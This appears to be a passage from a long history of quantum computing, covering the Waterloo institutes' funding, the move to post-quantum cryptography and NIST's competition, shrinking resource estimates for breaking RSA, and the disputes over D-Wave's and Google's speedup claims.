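There is more evidence for the Institute for Quantum Computing (IQC), but it is somewhat weaker. The federal evaluators interviewed 38 people, at least 20 of whom ran, oversaw, studied at or funded the institute. They took paper and citation counts from IQC's own reports and did not formally analyze them. According to those reports, yearly citations rose from about 4,000 in 2011 to 9,000 in 2012, which looks more like a change in the counting than in the science. The evaluators recorded how many students and postdocs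 applied and arrived, but not where they went afterwards. IQC later published its own figures. The *IQC Annual Report to ISED 2023-2024* gives a total of 40 faculty members worldwide, and the previous year's report lists alumni and past members at eleven Canadian universities, from British Columbia to Moncton. Scott Aaronson, a postdoc at IQC until 2007, went on to MIT.

### What a donor could do

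A donor interested in the subject, such as Lazaridis, could pay for a building and an endowment before there was any work to evaluate, then wait for results. In 2000 the NSF offered IQI five years of support for theory alone, but DARPA had already ended five-year funding after two years, and the Army's later grants depended on yearly milestones. Perimeter put most of its private money in an endowment so that it could hire people without having to win a new competition every few years.

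He also drew in public money, though it is hard to say how much. His company's timeline says that he convinced Ontario and Industry Canada to match a C$50 million pledge he made in 2007. But Ontario had announced its grant in March 2006, and an official told Research Money that the province had decided independently of his latest gift, though his earlier generosity had influenced it. Industry Canada also claimed credit for attracting money, calculating that each of its dollars had brought in five from others. Research Money's *Fransen leaving Industry Canada to head Waterloo's Institute for Quantum Computing* (2005) reports that IQC had hired a senior Industry Canada official as its executive director, which may have helped it win the federal grant a little over three years later.

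Private money had a smaller but clearer effect at Caltech. In 2000 the NSF had refused to pay for experiments, and a $5 million gift from the Moore Foundation helped the group show in 2010 that a combined institute deserved a much larger federal award. The foundation could take that risk because it didn't have to fit the proposal into either a physics or a computing programme.

This work didn't strictly require a philanthropist. Singapore's government made a similar long-term commitment with public funds, and IQI did some of the most influential work in the field on a series of ordinary grants. The agencies' short funding terms were a bigger problem for laboratories, which take years to build and can't move, than for postdocs, who expected to leave after three years anyway. Lazaridis's money made the most difference to laboratories, and IQC's experimenters had only just moved into their new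 building when the period ended in 2012.

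## Replacing the threatened cryptography in advance, 1996–2026

While the new institutes trained people who might one day build a quantum computer, cryptographers looked for codes that it couldn't break. Such a computer would threaten public-key cryptography, meaning RSA, codes based on discrete logarithms, and their more compact relatives, elliptic-curve codes. Ciphers for which both sides already share a secret key are much safer, because Grover's search gives only a quadratic speedup against them, which a longer key offsets. The replacements for public-key codes, called post-quantum cryptography, run on ordinary computers.

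BB84 offered another defence, since it lets two people agree on a key without relying on a mathematical problem being hard to solve. But it needs a quantum channel between them, its range is limited, and it can't verify who is at the other end. Żarski, Miszczak and colleagues (2026) report in *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* that several national security agencies consider it suitable only for niche uses.

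### Why the defence had to come first

In a typical internet connection, the two sides use a public-key method to agree on a secret key and then encrypt their messages with it. An eavesdropper can record and store all of this today. Once she has a large quantum computer, she can use Shor's algorithm to recover the key from the recording and read the messages, even if the two sides have upgraded their software since. Cloudflare, a company that carries much of the web's traffic, calls this "harvest-now-decrypt-later" in its review *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025).

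Michele Mosca, who co-founded the Waterloo institute, expressed the problem as an inequality. Let x be the number of years the data must stay secret, y the years it takes to replace the codes, and z the years until a machine can break the old ones. If x + y > z, some data will be exposed. Suppose x is 10 and y is 8. A message sent under the old code at the end of year 8 must stay secret until year 18, so a machine that arrives any earlier exposes it. If the machine arrives in year 12, it exposes everything recorded between years 2 and 8. If it arrives in year 9, even changing the codes immediately would not protect messages already sent today.

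Nobody could estimate z with any confidence, but the inequality shows why someone with long-lived secrets may have to act decades before the machine exists. Digital signatures, which prove who wrote a document or a piece of software, are less urgent, because a forgery can work only if the forger has the machine before someone checks the signature. The exceptions are signatures on software updates for devices such as satellites and industrial controllers, which may have to rely for decades on the checking method the manufacturer built in.

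### Hiding a secret in noisy equations

Many of the new codes rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points, usually in hundreds of dimensions. In 1996 Miklós Ajtai of IBM showed that random examples of one lattice problem are as hard as the worst cases of another. This matters because a code's random keys must be reliably hard to break. In the same year three mathematicians at Brown University presented NTRU, a practical code based on lattices. Most later designs build on learning with errors, a problem that Oded Regev published in 2005.

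A small example shows how it works. All arithmetic is modulo 17, and the secret is x = 3, y = 5. The owner publishes two equations that are only approximately true:

- 2x + 7y ≈ 8
- 11x + 4y ≈ 1

The exact values are 7 and 2, so the errors are +1 and −1. Ignoring the errors and solving as usual, by multiplying the first equation by 14 to match the x terms and subtracting the second, gives y = 1 and x = 9. This is wrong because the first equation's error was also multiplied by 14. With two unknowns, an attacker can try all 289 possibilities. With 512 unknowns and a larger modulus, trying them all is infeasible, and elimination mixes the errors until the secret can't be recovered.

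A sender can use the same equations to encrypt a message. Adding them gives 13x + 11y ≈ 9. To send a 0, the sender transmits 13, 11 and 9. To send a 1, she first adds 8, about half of 17, to the last number, which makes it 0 modulo 17. The owner computes 13 × 3 + 11 × 5, which is 9 modulo 17, and subtracts it from the last number, again modulo 17. A result near 0 means the sender sent a 0, and a result near 8 means she sent a 1. In a real system, the list of equations is long and the sender adds up a random selection of them.

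Shor's algorithm needs a function with a period, and nobody has found a way to derive one from these noisy equations that a quantum computer could use efficiently. Regev also proved that a fast method for solving random examples would give a fast quantum algorithm for approximate versions of standard lattice problems, even in the worst cases. This is good evidence that the random examples are no easier than the general problem, but the evidence that the general problem is hard is weaker, mainly that people have failed to solve it. The best known attacks take exponential time, and Żarski and colleagues note that quantum methods improve only the constant in the exponent.

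In April 2024, Yilei Chen posted what looked like a fast quantum algorithm for a version of learning with errors. Within about a week, two readers found a mistake that he couldn't repair. Cloudflare described a new quantum algorithm from this period as "a proper scare".

### What NIST's competition caught

In August 2015 the NSA announced that it would move to quantum-resistant codes "in the not too distant future". It advised organizations that had not yet changed from RSA to elliptic curves to save their money for the move to quantum-resistant codes. Barker's guess to Seffers of "many decades" was no reason to wait, since the time data must stay secret and the time needed to replace the codes can also add up to decades.

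NIST, which sets cryptographic standards for the US government, opened a public competition in December 2016. Anyone could submit a design or try to break someone else's. This openness mattered because trust in NIST had fallen in 2013, when reports based on Snowden's documents indicated that the NSA had put a back door into a random-number generator that NIST had standardized. NIST received 82 submissions, of which 69 met its requirements.

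Two well-regarded designs failed in 2022, and neither attack used a quantum computer. Rainbow was one of the three remaining finalists for signatures. Its public key was a set of quadratic equations in many unknowns, which the owner could solve using their hidden layered structure. Ward Beullens exploited this structure to recover a key in a weekend on a laptop.

SIKE, a method for agreeing on keys, used secret maps between elliptic curves. Each side had to publish where its map sent certain points so that the other could finish the calculation. Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru showed that this information was enough to reconstruct the map. Their program took about an hour on a single processor core to break the smallest version intended for use. NIST had advanced SIKE to a further round earlier that month.

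A government that had adopted either design to guard against future quantum computers would have been vulnerable to attacks by existing computers. The competition prevented this, though only just in SIKE's case, after more than four years of public examination. Google and Cloudflare had already tried SIKE on real web connections in 2019, combining it with an elliptic-curve method so that an attacker would have had to break both. Such hybrids are now the usual way to introduce post-quantum encryption.

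On 13 August 2024 NIST published its first three standards:

| Standard | Purpose | Based on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ML-KEM | Agreeing on keys | Structured lattices |
| ML-DSA | Signatures | Structured lattices |
| SLH-DSA | Signatures | Hash functions, which turn data into short fingerprints |

In March 2025 NIST also selected HQC, based on error-correcting codes, as a second method for agreeing on keys. It kept looking for other signature schemes, and another candidate soon failed. HAWK, a lattice design, had survived two rounds when the AI company Anthropic announced an attack on it in July 2026. Anthropic's model Mythos had worked semi-autonomously for about 60 hours, using roughly $100,000 of computing, according to Samaa TV's *Anthropic AI helps uncover fatal flaw in quantum-resistant HAWK algorithm*. The attack used a previously unnoticed symmetry in HAWK's lattice. It recovered the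 key of a small test version in under four hours on a 96-core server, as SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026) reported, and substantially weakened the full versions. HAWK's designers withdrew it on 29 July. Doubling the key size would have repaired it but made it less efficient than its competitors.

The two lattice standards have a possible weakness of their own. Ordinary learning with errors needs a large table of unrelated coefficients. ML-KEM builds its table from blocks in which each row is a shifted copy of the one before, apart from some changes of sign. Its smallest version needs only 1,024 numbers to specify a table of about 262,000. This structure makes ML-KEM compact and fast, but it also gives attackers a pattern they might be able to exploit.

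On 30 November 2026 Anthropic released a quantum algorithm, found by unreleased Claude models, that exploits this kind of structure. It runs in quasi-polynomial time, which for long enough keys is much faster than exponential. The Hacker News' *Claude AI Finds Quantum Attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA Math* (2026) reports that a review group of 21 cryptographers saw no practical threat. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the smallest standard versions, for which better attacks already exist. The algorithm gains its advantage as the blocks grow, but ML-KEM keeps them at 256 rows and uses more of them for higher security.

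The result still changes the long-term evidence. Anthropic said it now had less confidence in structured lattices, and three companion papers strengthened the case for unstructured ones. The review group expects people to improve the attack. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reports that the group asked NIST to standardize more varied codes, even if they are somewhat less efficient. The competition had been good at finding designs that ordinary computers could break, but it could test resistance to quantum computers only against known algorithms.

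### How large a machine?

Estimates usually target RSA-2048, where the number to be factored has 2,048 bits. In *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours*, Gidney and Ekerå (2019) estimated that factoring such a number would take eight hours with 20 million physical qubits. They assumed a flat grid of superconducting qubits that interact only with their neighbours, one error in 1,000 gates, one microsecond per round of error checks, and a control system that reacts in ten microseconds. The qubits use the surface code, the flat version of Kitaev's toric code.

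Six years later, Gidney (2025) estimated in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers* that, under the same assumptions, the task would take fewer than a million qubits and less than a week. Much of the saving came from a method by Clémence Chevignard, Pierre-Alain Fouque and André Schrottenloher for avoiding arithmetic on 2,048-bit numbers. The computer calculates a number's remainders on division by thousands of small primes, one prime after another. Together these remainders determine the full number, just as 8 is the only number below 15 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5. The algorithm needs only an approximate result, so the computer can add up the remainders' contributions in a register of 33 qubits.

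The exponent still takes 1,280 logical qubits, but they are idle most of the time. Gidney stored them in a denser code that uses 430 physical qubits for each, instead of the 1,352 an active one needs. Working space and room to prepare the special states that Toffoli gates require brought the total to 897,864 physical qubits. One run takes about 12 hours, and finding the factors takes about nine runs.

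The 2025 design needs fewer qubits than the 2019 one largely because it runs for longer. The total computation fell only from about 6.7 million qubit-days to 4.5 million. But an attacker who wants to read an old message can wait a week, and a machine with a million qubits should be much easier to build than one with 20 million.

Gidney saw no way to reduce the number of qubits by another factor of ten without changing his assumptions about the hardware. In 2026 several groups made different assumptions. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026) used codes that pack many logical qubits together but need connections between distant physical ones. Cain, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits*, used similar codes with atoms moved by lasers. Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues (2026), in *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*,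 chose a superconducting qubit that suffers phase errors but rarely flips.

| Estimate for RSA-2048 | Physical qubits | Time | Hardware |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours | Flat grid |
| Gidney, 2025 | Under 1 million | Under a week | The same |
| *The Pinnacle Architecture*, February 2026 | Under 100,000 | A month | Long-range connections |
| Cain and colleagues, March 2026 | About 102,000 | 97 days | Movable atoms, a thousandth of a second per round of checks |
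| Pappalardo and colleagues, October 2026 | 22,593 | 3.14 days | Cat qubits that flip about once a century |

The designs that need fewer qubits shift much of the difficulty to the hardware. Nobody has measured a cat qubit going anywhere near a century without flipping, and if it flips about once an hour, the estimate doubles to 45,000. The atomic design could work with 11,000 to 14,000 qubits, but the computation would then take years. Several members of the last two groups work for companies that build these kinds of qubits, so they have an interest in presenting them favorably. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, objected that the Pinnacle design needs ten connections per qubit and lacks an efficient way to interpret its error checks. Most of them work at Google, which builds its qubits in flat grids.

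Babbush and colleagues made their own estimate for elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects most web connections and Bitcoin. Its keys are much shorter than RSA keys of similar strength, which makes them easier for a quantum computer to break. The team estimated that a machine with fewer than half a million qubits could find a 256-bit key in about 20 minutes. They withheld the circuits for fear of misuse and published a cryptographic proof that they had them. The method stayed secret for only about three months, because others published a construction with similar resource requirements in June.

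The estimates for breaking RSA also kept falling. *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis* (2026) used a language model to improve the circuits, cutting the number of Toffoli gates from Gidney's figure of about 6.5 billion to under one billion. In early 2024 Scholten and colleagues had concluded that the machines in manufacturers' published plans would be too small for code-breaking, but they relied on resource estimates that soon became out of date. Existing machines have at most a few thousand physical qubits, which is still far too few for any of these designs.

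### Deadlines and use

Governments have mostly set deadlines between 2030 and 2035 for replacing the threatened cryptography. A White House budget office memo of June 2026 gives US agencies until the end of 2030 to protect key agreement in their most important systems and until the end of 2031 to protect signatures, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. Most other systems should follow by 2035. EU countries are supposed to start by the end of 2026, finish high-risk systems by the end of 2030, and change as many others as feasible by 2035. Gidney supports such dates, although he doesn't expect a large enough quantum computer by 2030: "I prefer security to not be contingent on progress being slow."

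Key agreement has changed fastest. In the last week of October 2025, more than half of the human web traffic that Cloudflare handled used post-quantum encryption. By September 2026, Apple's systems, the remote-login program OpenSSH and the programming languages Java and Go supported it too, usually in hybrid form. This happened quickly because a few companies control the main browsers and servers, and most users didn't have to do anything.

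Organizations that run their own networks were slower. Only 18% of Fortune 500 networks supported quantum-resistant web connections in October 2025, according to an article reposted by SoylentNews. Signatures are harder for everyone to replace, partly because the new ones are larger. An elliptic-curve signature takes 64 bytes and the smallest ML-DSA signature takes 2,420, which is a serious problem for a sensor with a slow radio link. Every organization that issues or checks certificates, the signed documents that link a website to its key, also has to switch to new ones.

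Shor's algorithm gave cryptographers an early warning in 1994, and scientifically the warning worked. By 2005, they had identified the mathematical problem on which the main replacements are based. Institutions took longer. NIST opened its competition in 2016 and published standards in 2024, and governments expect to finish replacing the threatened cryptography in about 2035.

Some of the delay was useful. Rainbow dates from 2005 and the idea behind SIKE from 2011, so a standard chosen around 2012 might have included a design that was later broken. But signatures based on hash functions date from the 1970s and have held up well against attack. NIST could have standardized a general-purpose version years earlier for devices that were hard to update, although the signatures would have been large. For key agreement, several more years of attacks on lattices probably made the choice safer, but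 the wait also gave eavesdroppers more time to record encrypted traffic. At the start of 2024, only a few per cent of web connections had post-quantum protection, and upgrading later cannot protect traffic that has already been copied.

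## D-Wave and the claims of quantum supremacy, 2007–2026

In 2007 D-Wave Systems, a small Canadian company, said it had a quantum computer ready for customers. On 13 February it invited about 300 people to the Computer History Museum in California, where a laptop solved a Sudoku puzzle with help from Orion, a 16-qubit machine in Vancouver. Orion also matched molecules and worked out a seating plan for a party. The Register's *D-Wave qubits in the era of Quantum Computing* (2007) reported that D-Wave planned to have a 1,024-qubit chip in the third quarter of 2008.

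The company gave few technical details, and the puzzles proved little because sixteen qubits have only 65,536 settings, which a laptop can try one by one. Aaronson wrote in *The Orion Quantum Computer Anti-Hype FAQ* that even a perfect machine of this size would be about as useful to industry "as a roast-beef sandwich". Cartlidge (2007) reported in *Quantum computing – a commercial reality?* that, by D-Wave's own account, Orion was about 100 times slower than the best classical program on one of the firm's PCs.

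### How an annealer works

Orion was a quantum annealer, a special-purpose device that searches for low-energy states of a system the user programs. It couldn't run Shor's algorithm or any other sequence of gates.

Seating guests at two tables shows how a problem can be written as an energy. Each guest gets the value +1 or −1, depending on the table. A pair of guests adds −1 to the energy if the seating suits them and +1 if it doesn't. If three guests all dislike each other, at least two must share a table, so the lowest possible energy is −1 − 1 + 1 = −1. Physicists call a large system with conflicting constraints like these a spin glass. Finding its lowest energy is at least as hard as any problem in NP, so nobody expects a fast method for the worst cases, quantum or classical.

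The standard classical method, simulated annealing, imitates the slow cooling of a metal. The program changes one value at a time. It accepts every change that lowers the energy and some that raise it, but fewer of the latter as the simulated temperature falls. Accepting changes that raise the energy lets it escape from arrangements that no single change can improve. The time needed to escape grows exponentially with the height of the energy barrier.

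A quantum annealer starts with every qubit in an equal superposition of its two values. In D-Wave's machines, a qubit is a superconducting loop in which the current flows clockwise or anticlockwise. The machine gradually weakens the field that keeps the qubits in superposition and strengthens the couplings that encode the problem. If it did this slowly enough and without noise, the qubits would stay in their lowest-energy state, which would encode the answer at the end. The qubits can also tunnel through an energy barrier instead of climbing it. The time this takes grows exponentially with the number of qubits that have to flip together, so tunnelling helps most when barriers are tall but narrow.

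The user of a gate-based machine chooses every step and can arrange for wrong answers to cancel, while an annealer's user sets only the couplings and fields. D-Wave's couplings were also of a restricted kind, for which the lowest-energy state needs no negative amplitudes. Ordinary computers can often imitate such states with quantum Monte Carlo, a random-sampling method.

A correct answer from an annealer is also weak evidence that the machine is quantum. Aaronson points out in *Quantum computing in the newz* that if decoherence ruins a run of Shor's algorithm, the output is garbage, but an annealer without coherence can still work as a decent classical annealer.

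D-Wave's founder Geordie Rose told Cartlidge that he hoped for a quadratic speedup at most. Some press reports promised far more, and one article said quantum computers could solve NP-complete problems "in one shot". Vazirani complained in a letter to the editor that the article "sets a new standard for sloppy science journalism". Aaronson reprinted the letter in *The Vazmeister enters the fray*.

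### Customers and outside tests

In May 2011 D-Wave sold a 128-qubit machine, the D-Wave One, to the defence company Lockheed Martin for a reported $10 million. A few weeks earlier, D-Wave had published evidence of quantum behaviour in eight qubits. Merali reported in *First Commercial Quantum Computer Is Sold* that classical heat fluctuations could matter only above 45 millikelvin, and that the device worked below that temperature. Aaronson told her that an enormous gap remained between this evidence and a chip that beats ordinary computers at something interesting.

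Lockheed's purchase did more to settle the argument than D-Wave's own paper, because the machine went to the University of Southern California, where academics could test it. They ran many random spin-glass problems on 108 qubits, and most were either very easy or very hard for the machine. Quantum Monte Carlo showed the same pattern, but simulated annealing did not. Two IBM physicists soon proposed a classical model that they said could also explain the pattern, and the university's group answered with further evidence. Aaronson accepted that the machine was probably doing quantum annealing.

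The evidence on speed was less favourable, although in May 2013 Catherine McGeoch and Cong Wang reported that a newer D-Wave machine was about 3,600 times faster than the commercial program CPLEX. The same month, Google and NASA announced a joint laboratory with a D-Wave Two. The BCBusiness article *D-Wave's Quantum Leap* gives the machine's reported price as $15 million.

CPLEX, an exact solver, has to prove that no better answer exists, while an annealer only has to find a good one. In *D-Wave*, Aaronson described a fairer comparison that the Californian group had already made. Sergei Isakov, a postdoc with the physicist Matthias Troyer in Zurich, had written a simulated annealing program that ran on an ordinary computer and solved the D-Wave One's own type of problem about 15 times faster than the machine did. Within days Alex Selby announced on Aaronson's blog that he had also beaten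 the newer machine on one class of McGeoch and Wang's problems, and he published his code so that anyone could check the result. Most press reports still gave only the figure of 3,600.

### What counts as a speedup

Rønnow, Wang and colleagues (2014), in *Defining and detecting quantum speedup*, set out to make such disputes easier to settle. They defined speedup as the classical time divided by the quantum time for a problem of size N, and looked at whether this ratio grows with N. The result depends on the classical competitor:

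| Kind of speedup | The quantum device beats |
| --- | --- |
| Provable | Every possible classical algorithm, with a proof |
| Strong | The best possible classical algorithm, known or not |
| Ordinary | The best classical algorithm available |
| Potential | One particular algorithm, or a few |
| Limited | Classical algorithms that take the same approach |

Rønnow and colleagues tested for the last and weakest practical kind of speedup by comparing a D-Wave Two with 503 working qubits to simulated annealing on random spin glasses. One anneal took 20 microseconds and often failed, so they calculated how many were needed for a 99% chance of at least one success. If each anneal succeeds 1% of the time, for example, 459 are needed, which take about 9 milliseconds.

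Rønnow and colleagues had to avoid two mistakes when comparing the D-Wave machine with an ordinary processor. First, the machine couldn't anneal in less than 20 microseconds, which was longer than ideal for every problem they tried. If the ideal were 2 microseconds for a small problem and 20 for a large one, a machine that took 20 on both would seem not to slow down, but only because it ran longer than necessary on the small one. Second, the machine used more of its qubits on larger problems, while an ordinary processor stays the same size. They therefore divided the classical time by the problem size, N, as if the classical computer's hardware also grew with the problem.

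They found no speedup across the whole set of problems. On the harder ones, the D-Wave Two's relative performance improved and then worsened as problem size grew. The 20-microsecond minimum could only have made this trend look better than it was. The machine was sometimes ten times faster than simulated annealing on individual problems, but on many it was at least 100 times slower. Results on one subset suggested a limited speedup, but the minimum time could also explain them. The test was well designed but narrow, and they wrote that other kinds of problem might give a different result. *Viewing Vanilla Quantum Annealing Through Spin Glasses* (2017) notes that random problems on D-Wave's sparse grid of couplings may have been too easy to show an advantage.

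### A hundred million times faster than what?

Google's researchers, including Isakov, who had moved there, then designed a problem to suit the machine. *What is the Computational Value of Finite Range Tunneling?* (Denchev, Boixo and colleagues, 2015) describes the problem, built from pairs of eight-qubit clusters. In each pair, a weak field pulls the qubits of one cluster up with a total strength of 3.52, while four couplings to the other cluster pull them down with a strength of 4. The cluster points up early in the anneal, but the lowest energy requires all eight qubits to point down. If they flip one at a time, they break couplings inside the cluster, and the energy rises by about 15.5 units before falling to about 1 unit below where it started. The barrier's height makes it hard for simulated annealing to cross, but it is only eight qubits wide, which favours tunnelling.

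With 945 qubits, the D-Wave 2X found the answer about 180 million times faster than simulated annealing, which typically needed a billion runs on one processor core. It was also up to 100 million times faster than quantum Monte Carlo, though this advantage did not grow with the size of the problem. Many news reports described these results as a 100-million-fold speedup over ordinary computers.

Denchev and colleagues had themselves written that "one cannot claim a quantum speedup for D-Wave 2X". Selby's program, based on earlier work by Firas Hamze and Nando de Freitas, beat the D-Wave machine on these problems. It groups neighbouring qubits into larger variables and flips them together, so the barrier never forms. In *Google, D-Wave, and the case of the factor-10^8 speedup for WHAT?*, Aaronson added that the test compared specialized hardware with a general-purpose chip that had to simulate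 that hardware. But he also thought the experiment proved that groups of eight qubits tunnelled together and that this helped the computation.

Denchev and colleagues expected grouping methods to fail on future chips with more connections, but Selby disputed their explanation of why his program worked. *Strengths and weaknesses of weak-strong cluster problems* (2016) compared a wide range of classical methods and concluded that even D-Wave's scaling advantage over simpler algorithms might disappear on larger problems.

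The pattern continued in 2017, when D-Wave began selling a 2,000-qubit machine. Its chief executive told Bloomberg, in *D-Wave Claims Leap in Quantum Computing, Researchers Skeptical*, that the company was seeing an advantage over the best classical methods. A D-Wave team that now included McGeoch claimed a 2,500-fold speedup, as Aaronson reported in *Insert D-Wave Post Here*. Three physicists then showed that an ordinary matching algorithm could solve this type of problem exactly in polynomial time. A more careful study, *Demonstration of a scaling advantage for a quantum annealer over simulated annealing* (2017), used problems for which a 20-microsecond anneal was not too long. The machine scaled better than simulated annealing, but a classical simulation of quantum annealing scaled better still.

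In March 2025 D-Wave claimed success at a different task, simulating the behaviour of magnetic materials. Its researchers reported in *Science* that they had done this with anneals lasting only nanoseconds, too short for decoherence to do much damage. The company said the same work would take the Frontier supercomputer nearly a million years. In 2007 Rose had said that Orion could not simulate other quantum systems, but such simulation was now D-Wave's best case for its machines.

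Two groups of physicists challenged the claim almost at once. One, at the Flatiron Institute and New York University, reproduced some of the two- and three-dimensional cases on ordinary computers with a method that mainly tracks entanglement between neighbours. The other, at EPFL in Lausanne, had success with a different approximation. D-Wave replied that neither group had covered its largest and most densely connected systems or everything it had measured. That reply is fair, but it supports a much narrower claim than the original one, that the whole task would take an ordinary computer a million years.

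### A contest for gate-based machines

Gate-based machines had a separate contest, over "quantum supremacy." Preskill proposed the name at a physics conference in Brussels in October 2011 for the point at which controlled quantum systems do things that ordinary computers can't. The task didn't have to be useful. Preskill (2012) suggested in *Quantum computing and the entanglement frontier* that simulating exotic states of matter might reach that point sooner than running an algorithm like Shor's.

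Google's group chose random circuits instead. *Characterizing Quantum Supremacy in Near-Term Devices* (2016) set out the task and the criterion for success three years before the group had results, and estimated that about 50 qubits would be enough. D-Wave had rarely specified a test before making its claims. The theory behind Google's task was still incomplete, but outsiders knew what Google had to do and could prepare to compete.

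The test's score, the cross-entropy, measures how strongly a device favours the outputs that the circuit makes likely. Take a two-qubit circuit whose four outputs have ideal probabilities of 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 0. An ordinary computer calculates the ideal probability of each string the device produced, averages these probabilities, multiplies by the number of possible strings, four, and subtracts 1. Random guesses average 1/4, so they score 0. A perfect device produces the likely strings more often, which raises the average to 4/9 + 1/36 + 1/36 = 1/2, so it scores 1. The same two scores hold for large random circuits. A device that runs perfectly 1% of the time and outputs noise otherwise would score about 0.01.

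In 2019 Google ran this test on Sycamore, a chip with 53 working qubits. The hardest circuits had 1,113 single-qubit gates and 430 two-qubit gates, according to *Superconducting Quantum Computing* (2020), and Google predicted that only 0.2% of runs would be free of errors. If each two-qubit gate works 99.4% of the time, for instance, all 430 work in about 7.5% of runs, and errors in the other gates and in measurement reduce this further. The random error in the score is about one divided by the square root of the number of strings, so it takes several million strings to distinguish 0.002 from 0 with confidence.

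Nobody could calculate the ideal probabilities for the hardest circuits at the time, so Google had to infer the score. *What Have Google's Random Quantum Circuit Simulation Experiments Demonstrated about Quantum Supremacy?* (2020) describes how Google compared Sycamore with supercomputer simulations on easier circuits and, for the hardest ones, used a model based on the error rates of Sycamore's parts. Google said that Sycamore had taken 200 seconds to do what would take Summit, then the most powerful supercomputer, about 10,000 years.

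### How 10,000 years became less than a minute

IBM, which had built Summit and was developing its own quantum computers, replied within days of the result's publication that Summit could do the computation in two and a half days. Google had assumed that all 2⁵³ amplitudes would not fit in Summit's memory, so it had used a method that needs less memory but far more time. At 8 bytes each, the amplitudes take up about 72 petabytes. *Leveraging Secondary Storage to Simulate Deep 54-qubit Sycamore Circuits* (2019) proposed storing them on Summit's disks. IBM estimated the running time but never ran the simulation, and each extra qubit would double the storage, so the method would not work for slightly larger chips. But it showed that Google had compared Sycamore with the wrong classical method.

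In 2021 three researchers in Beijing used a better method to produce a million strings in about 15 hours on 512 graphics processors. They calculated only the amplitudes they needed and accepted a score as low as Sycamore's. According to *Questions and Concerns About Google's Quantum Supremacy Claim* (2023), several groups have found algorithms about ten billion times faster than Google's. With such an algorithm, a 10,000-year computation would take about half a minute on the same computer.

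| Classical competitor | Time | Sycamore's lead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google's estimate for Summit, 2019 | 10,000 years | About 1.6 billion times |
| IBM's estimate for Summit, 2019 | 2.5 days | About 1,000 times |
| 512 graphics processors, 2021 | 15 hours | About 270 times |
| An algorithm ten orders of magnitude faster | 30 seconds | None |

The same progress confirmed that Google's experiment had worked. Google had published its strings, and in 2022 a Chinese group used a new Sunway supercomputer to calculate the ideal probabilities of three million of them. The score came to 0.19%, close to Google's estimate of 0.22%. Google had assessed its own device correctly but underestimated what other people's computers could do by a factor of billions. The limits of those computers are harder to estimate because they depend on algorithms that nobody has thought of yet.

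Later groups have mostly tried to stay ahead of classical computers by running larger experiments. In 2021 a group in Hefei, China, used 56 qubits of its Zuchongzhi processor for a task 100 to 1,000 times harder to simulate than Sycamore's. *Strong quantum computational advantage using a superconducting quantum processor* (2021) estimated that the best supercomputer would need at least eight years for the task, which Zuchongzhi finished in about 1.2 hours. Google's original estimate for Sycamore would have implied at least a million years, so the Hefei group had already accepted most of the correction to it. In December 2024 Google announced that its 105-qubit Willow chip had taken under five minutes for a sampling task that would take the Frontier supercomputer 10²⁵ years. Even a simulation ten billion times faster would take 10¹⁵ years. But nobody can calculate the score for Willow's hardest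 circuits directly, so the claim again relies on extrapolating from easier ones.

In October 2025 Google reported a result that others could check more easily. The group ran a circuit on Willow, disturbed one qubit, ran the circuit backwards and measured another qubit. If the disturbance has not spread to the second qubit, that qubit returns to its starting state. Repeating this gives a number, called an out-of-time-order correlator, that describes how fast information spreads. The number should come out the same on any good enough quantum computer, unlike a list of random strings. Google estimated that Willow did this about 13,000 times faster than the Frontier supercomputer could.

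Spiropulu and Neven wrote in 2026 that such correlators can help work out the structure of molecules from magnetic resonance data, and called this the first AI-relevant algorithm on which a quantum computer had beaten supercomputers. The evidence for usefulness is still thin, because Google's first demonstration on molecules was small enough to simulate. The 13,000-fold speedup is also much smaller than the one Google claimed for Sycamore, and that lead lasted only a few years.

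### Money and reputation

In 2007 Aaronson thought that if D-Wave failed, many journalists and policymakers would probably decide that quantum computing was bunk. A D-Wave supporter argued on the blog Wavewatching that the company's rush to market would bring more private money into the whole field.

D-Wave certainly benefited from its promises. It had raised $38 million by 2007, about half of it from the Canadian government, and Aaronson estimated that it had spent about $100 million by 2013. The thousand-qubit chip it had promised for 2008 did not arrive until 2015, but the company still found customers. The collapse that Aaronson feared did not happen. Google hired John Martinis's group from the University of California, Santa Barbara, in 2014 to build gate-based chips while it was still testing its D-Wave machine. But this does not show that D-Wave helped, because Shor's algorithm and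 better qubits would have attracted investors anyway.

Researchers put considerable time and computing power into testing D-Wave's machines. Troyer's group spent months writing programs to compete with the D-Wave One, and Google's 2015 comparison used millions of processor cores for several days. Some of this work proved useful elsewhere. Isakov, whose program had beaten the D-Wave One, and Sergio Boixo, his collaborator on both annealing studies, later helped design the test that Google used for Sycamore.

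## The turn to noisy near-term machines, 2014–2023

The random circuits that Google ran on Sycamore in 2019 had no practical use. Preskill had asked what else a machine of that size might do in a talk at a business conference in December 2017. He turned the talk into *Quantum Computing in the NISQ era and beyond* (2018), where he coined the term "noisy intermediate-scale quantum" (NISQ) for machines with 50 to a few hundred qubits and no error correction. He started at 50 because even the largest supercomputers can't simulate more qubits than that by brute force.

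### A thousand gates

In 2018 the best two-qubit gates failed slightly more often than once in 1,000 operations, and many were much worse. At an error rate of 0.1%, 100 gates all work about 90% of the time, 1,000 gates 37% of the time, and 5,000 gates less than 1% of the time. Preskill therefore expected noise to overwhelm the result of any circuit with well over 1,000 gates. Gidney's design for breaking RSA-2048 needs billions of gates. On 100 qubits, one layer of a circuit can contain 50 two-qubit gates, so 1,000 gates can fit in only 20 layers.

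Preskill called this estimate naive, because some errors do little harm. In certain simulations, for example, the damage from an early error fades before the end. But he warned that a circuit that tolerates noise may also be easier to simulate on an ordinary computer.

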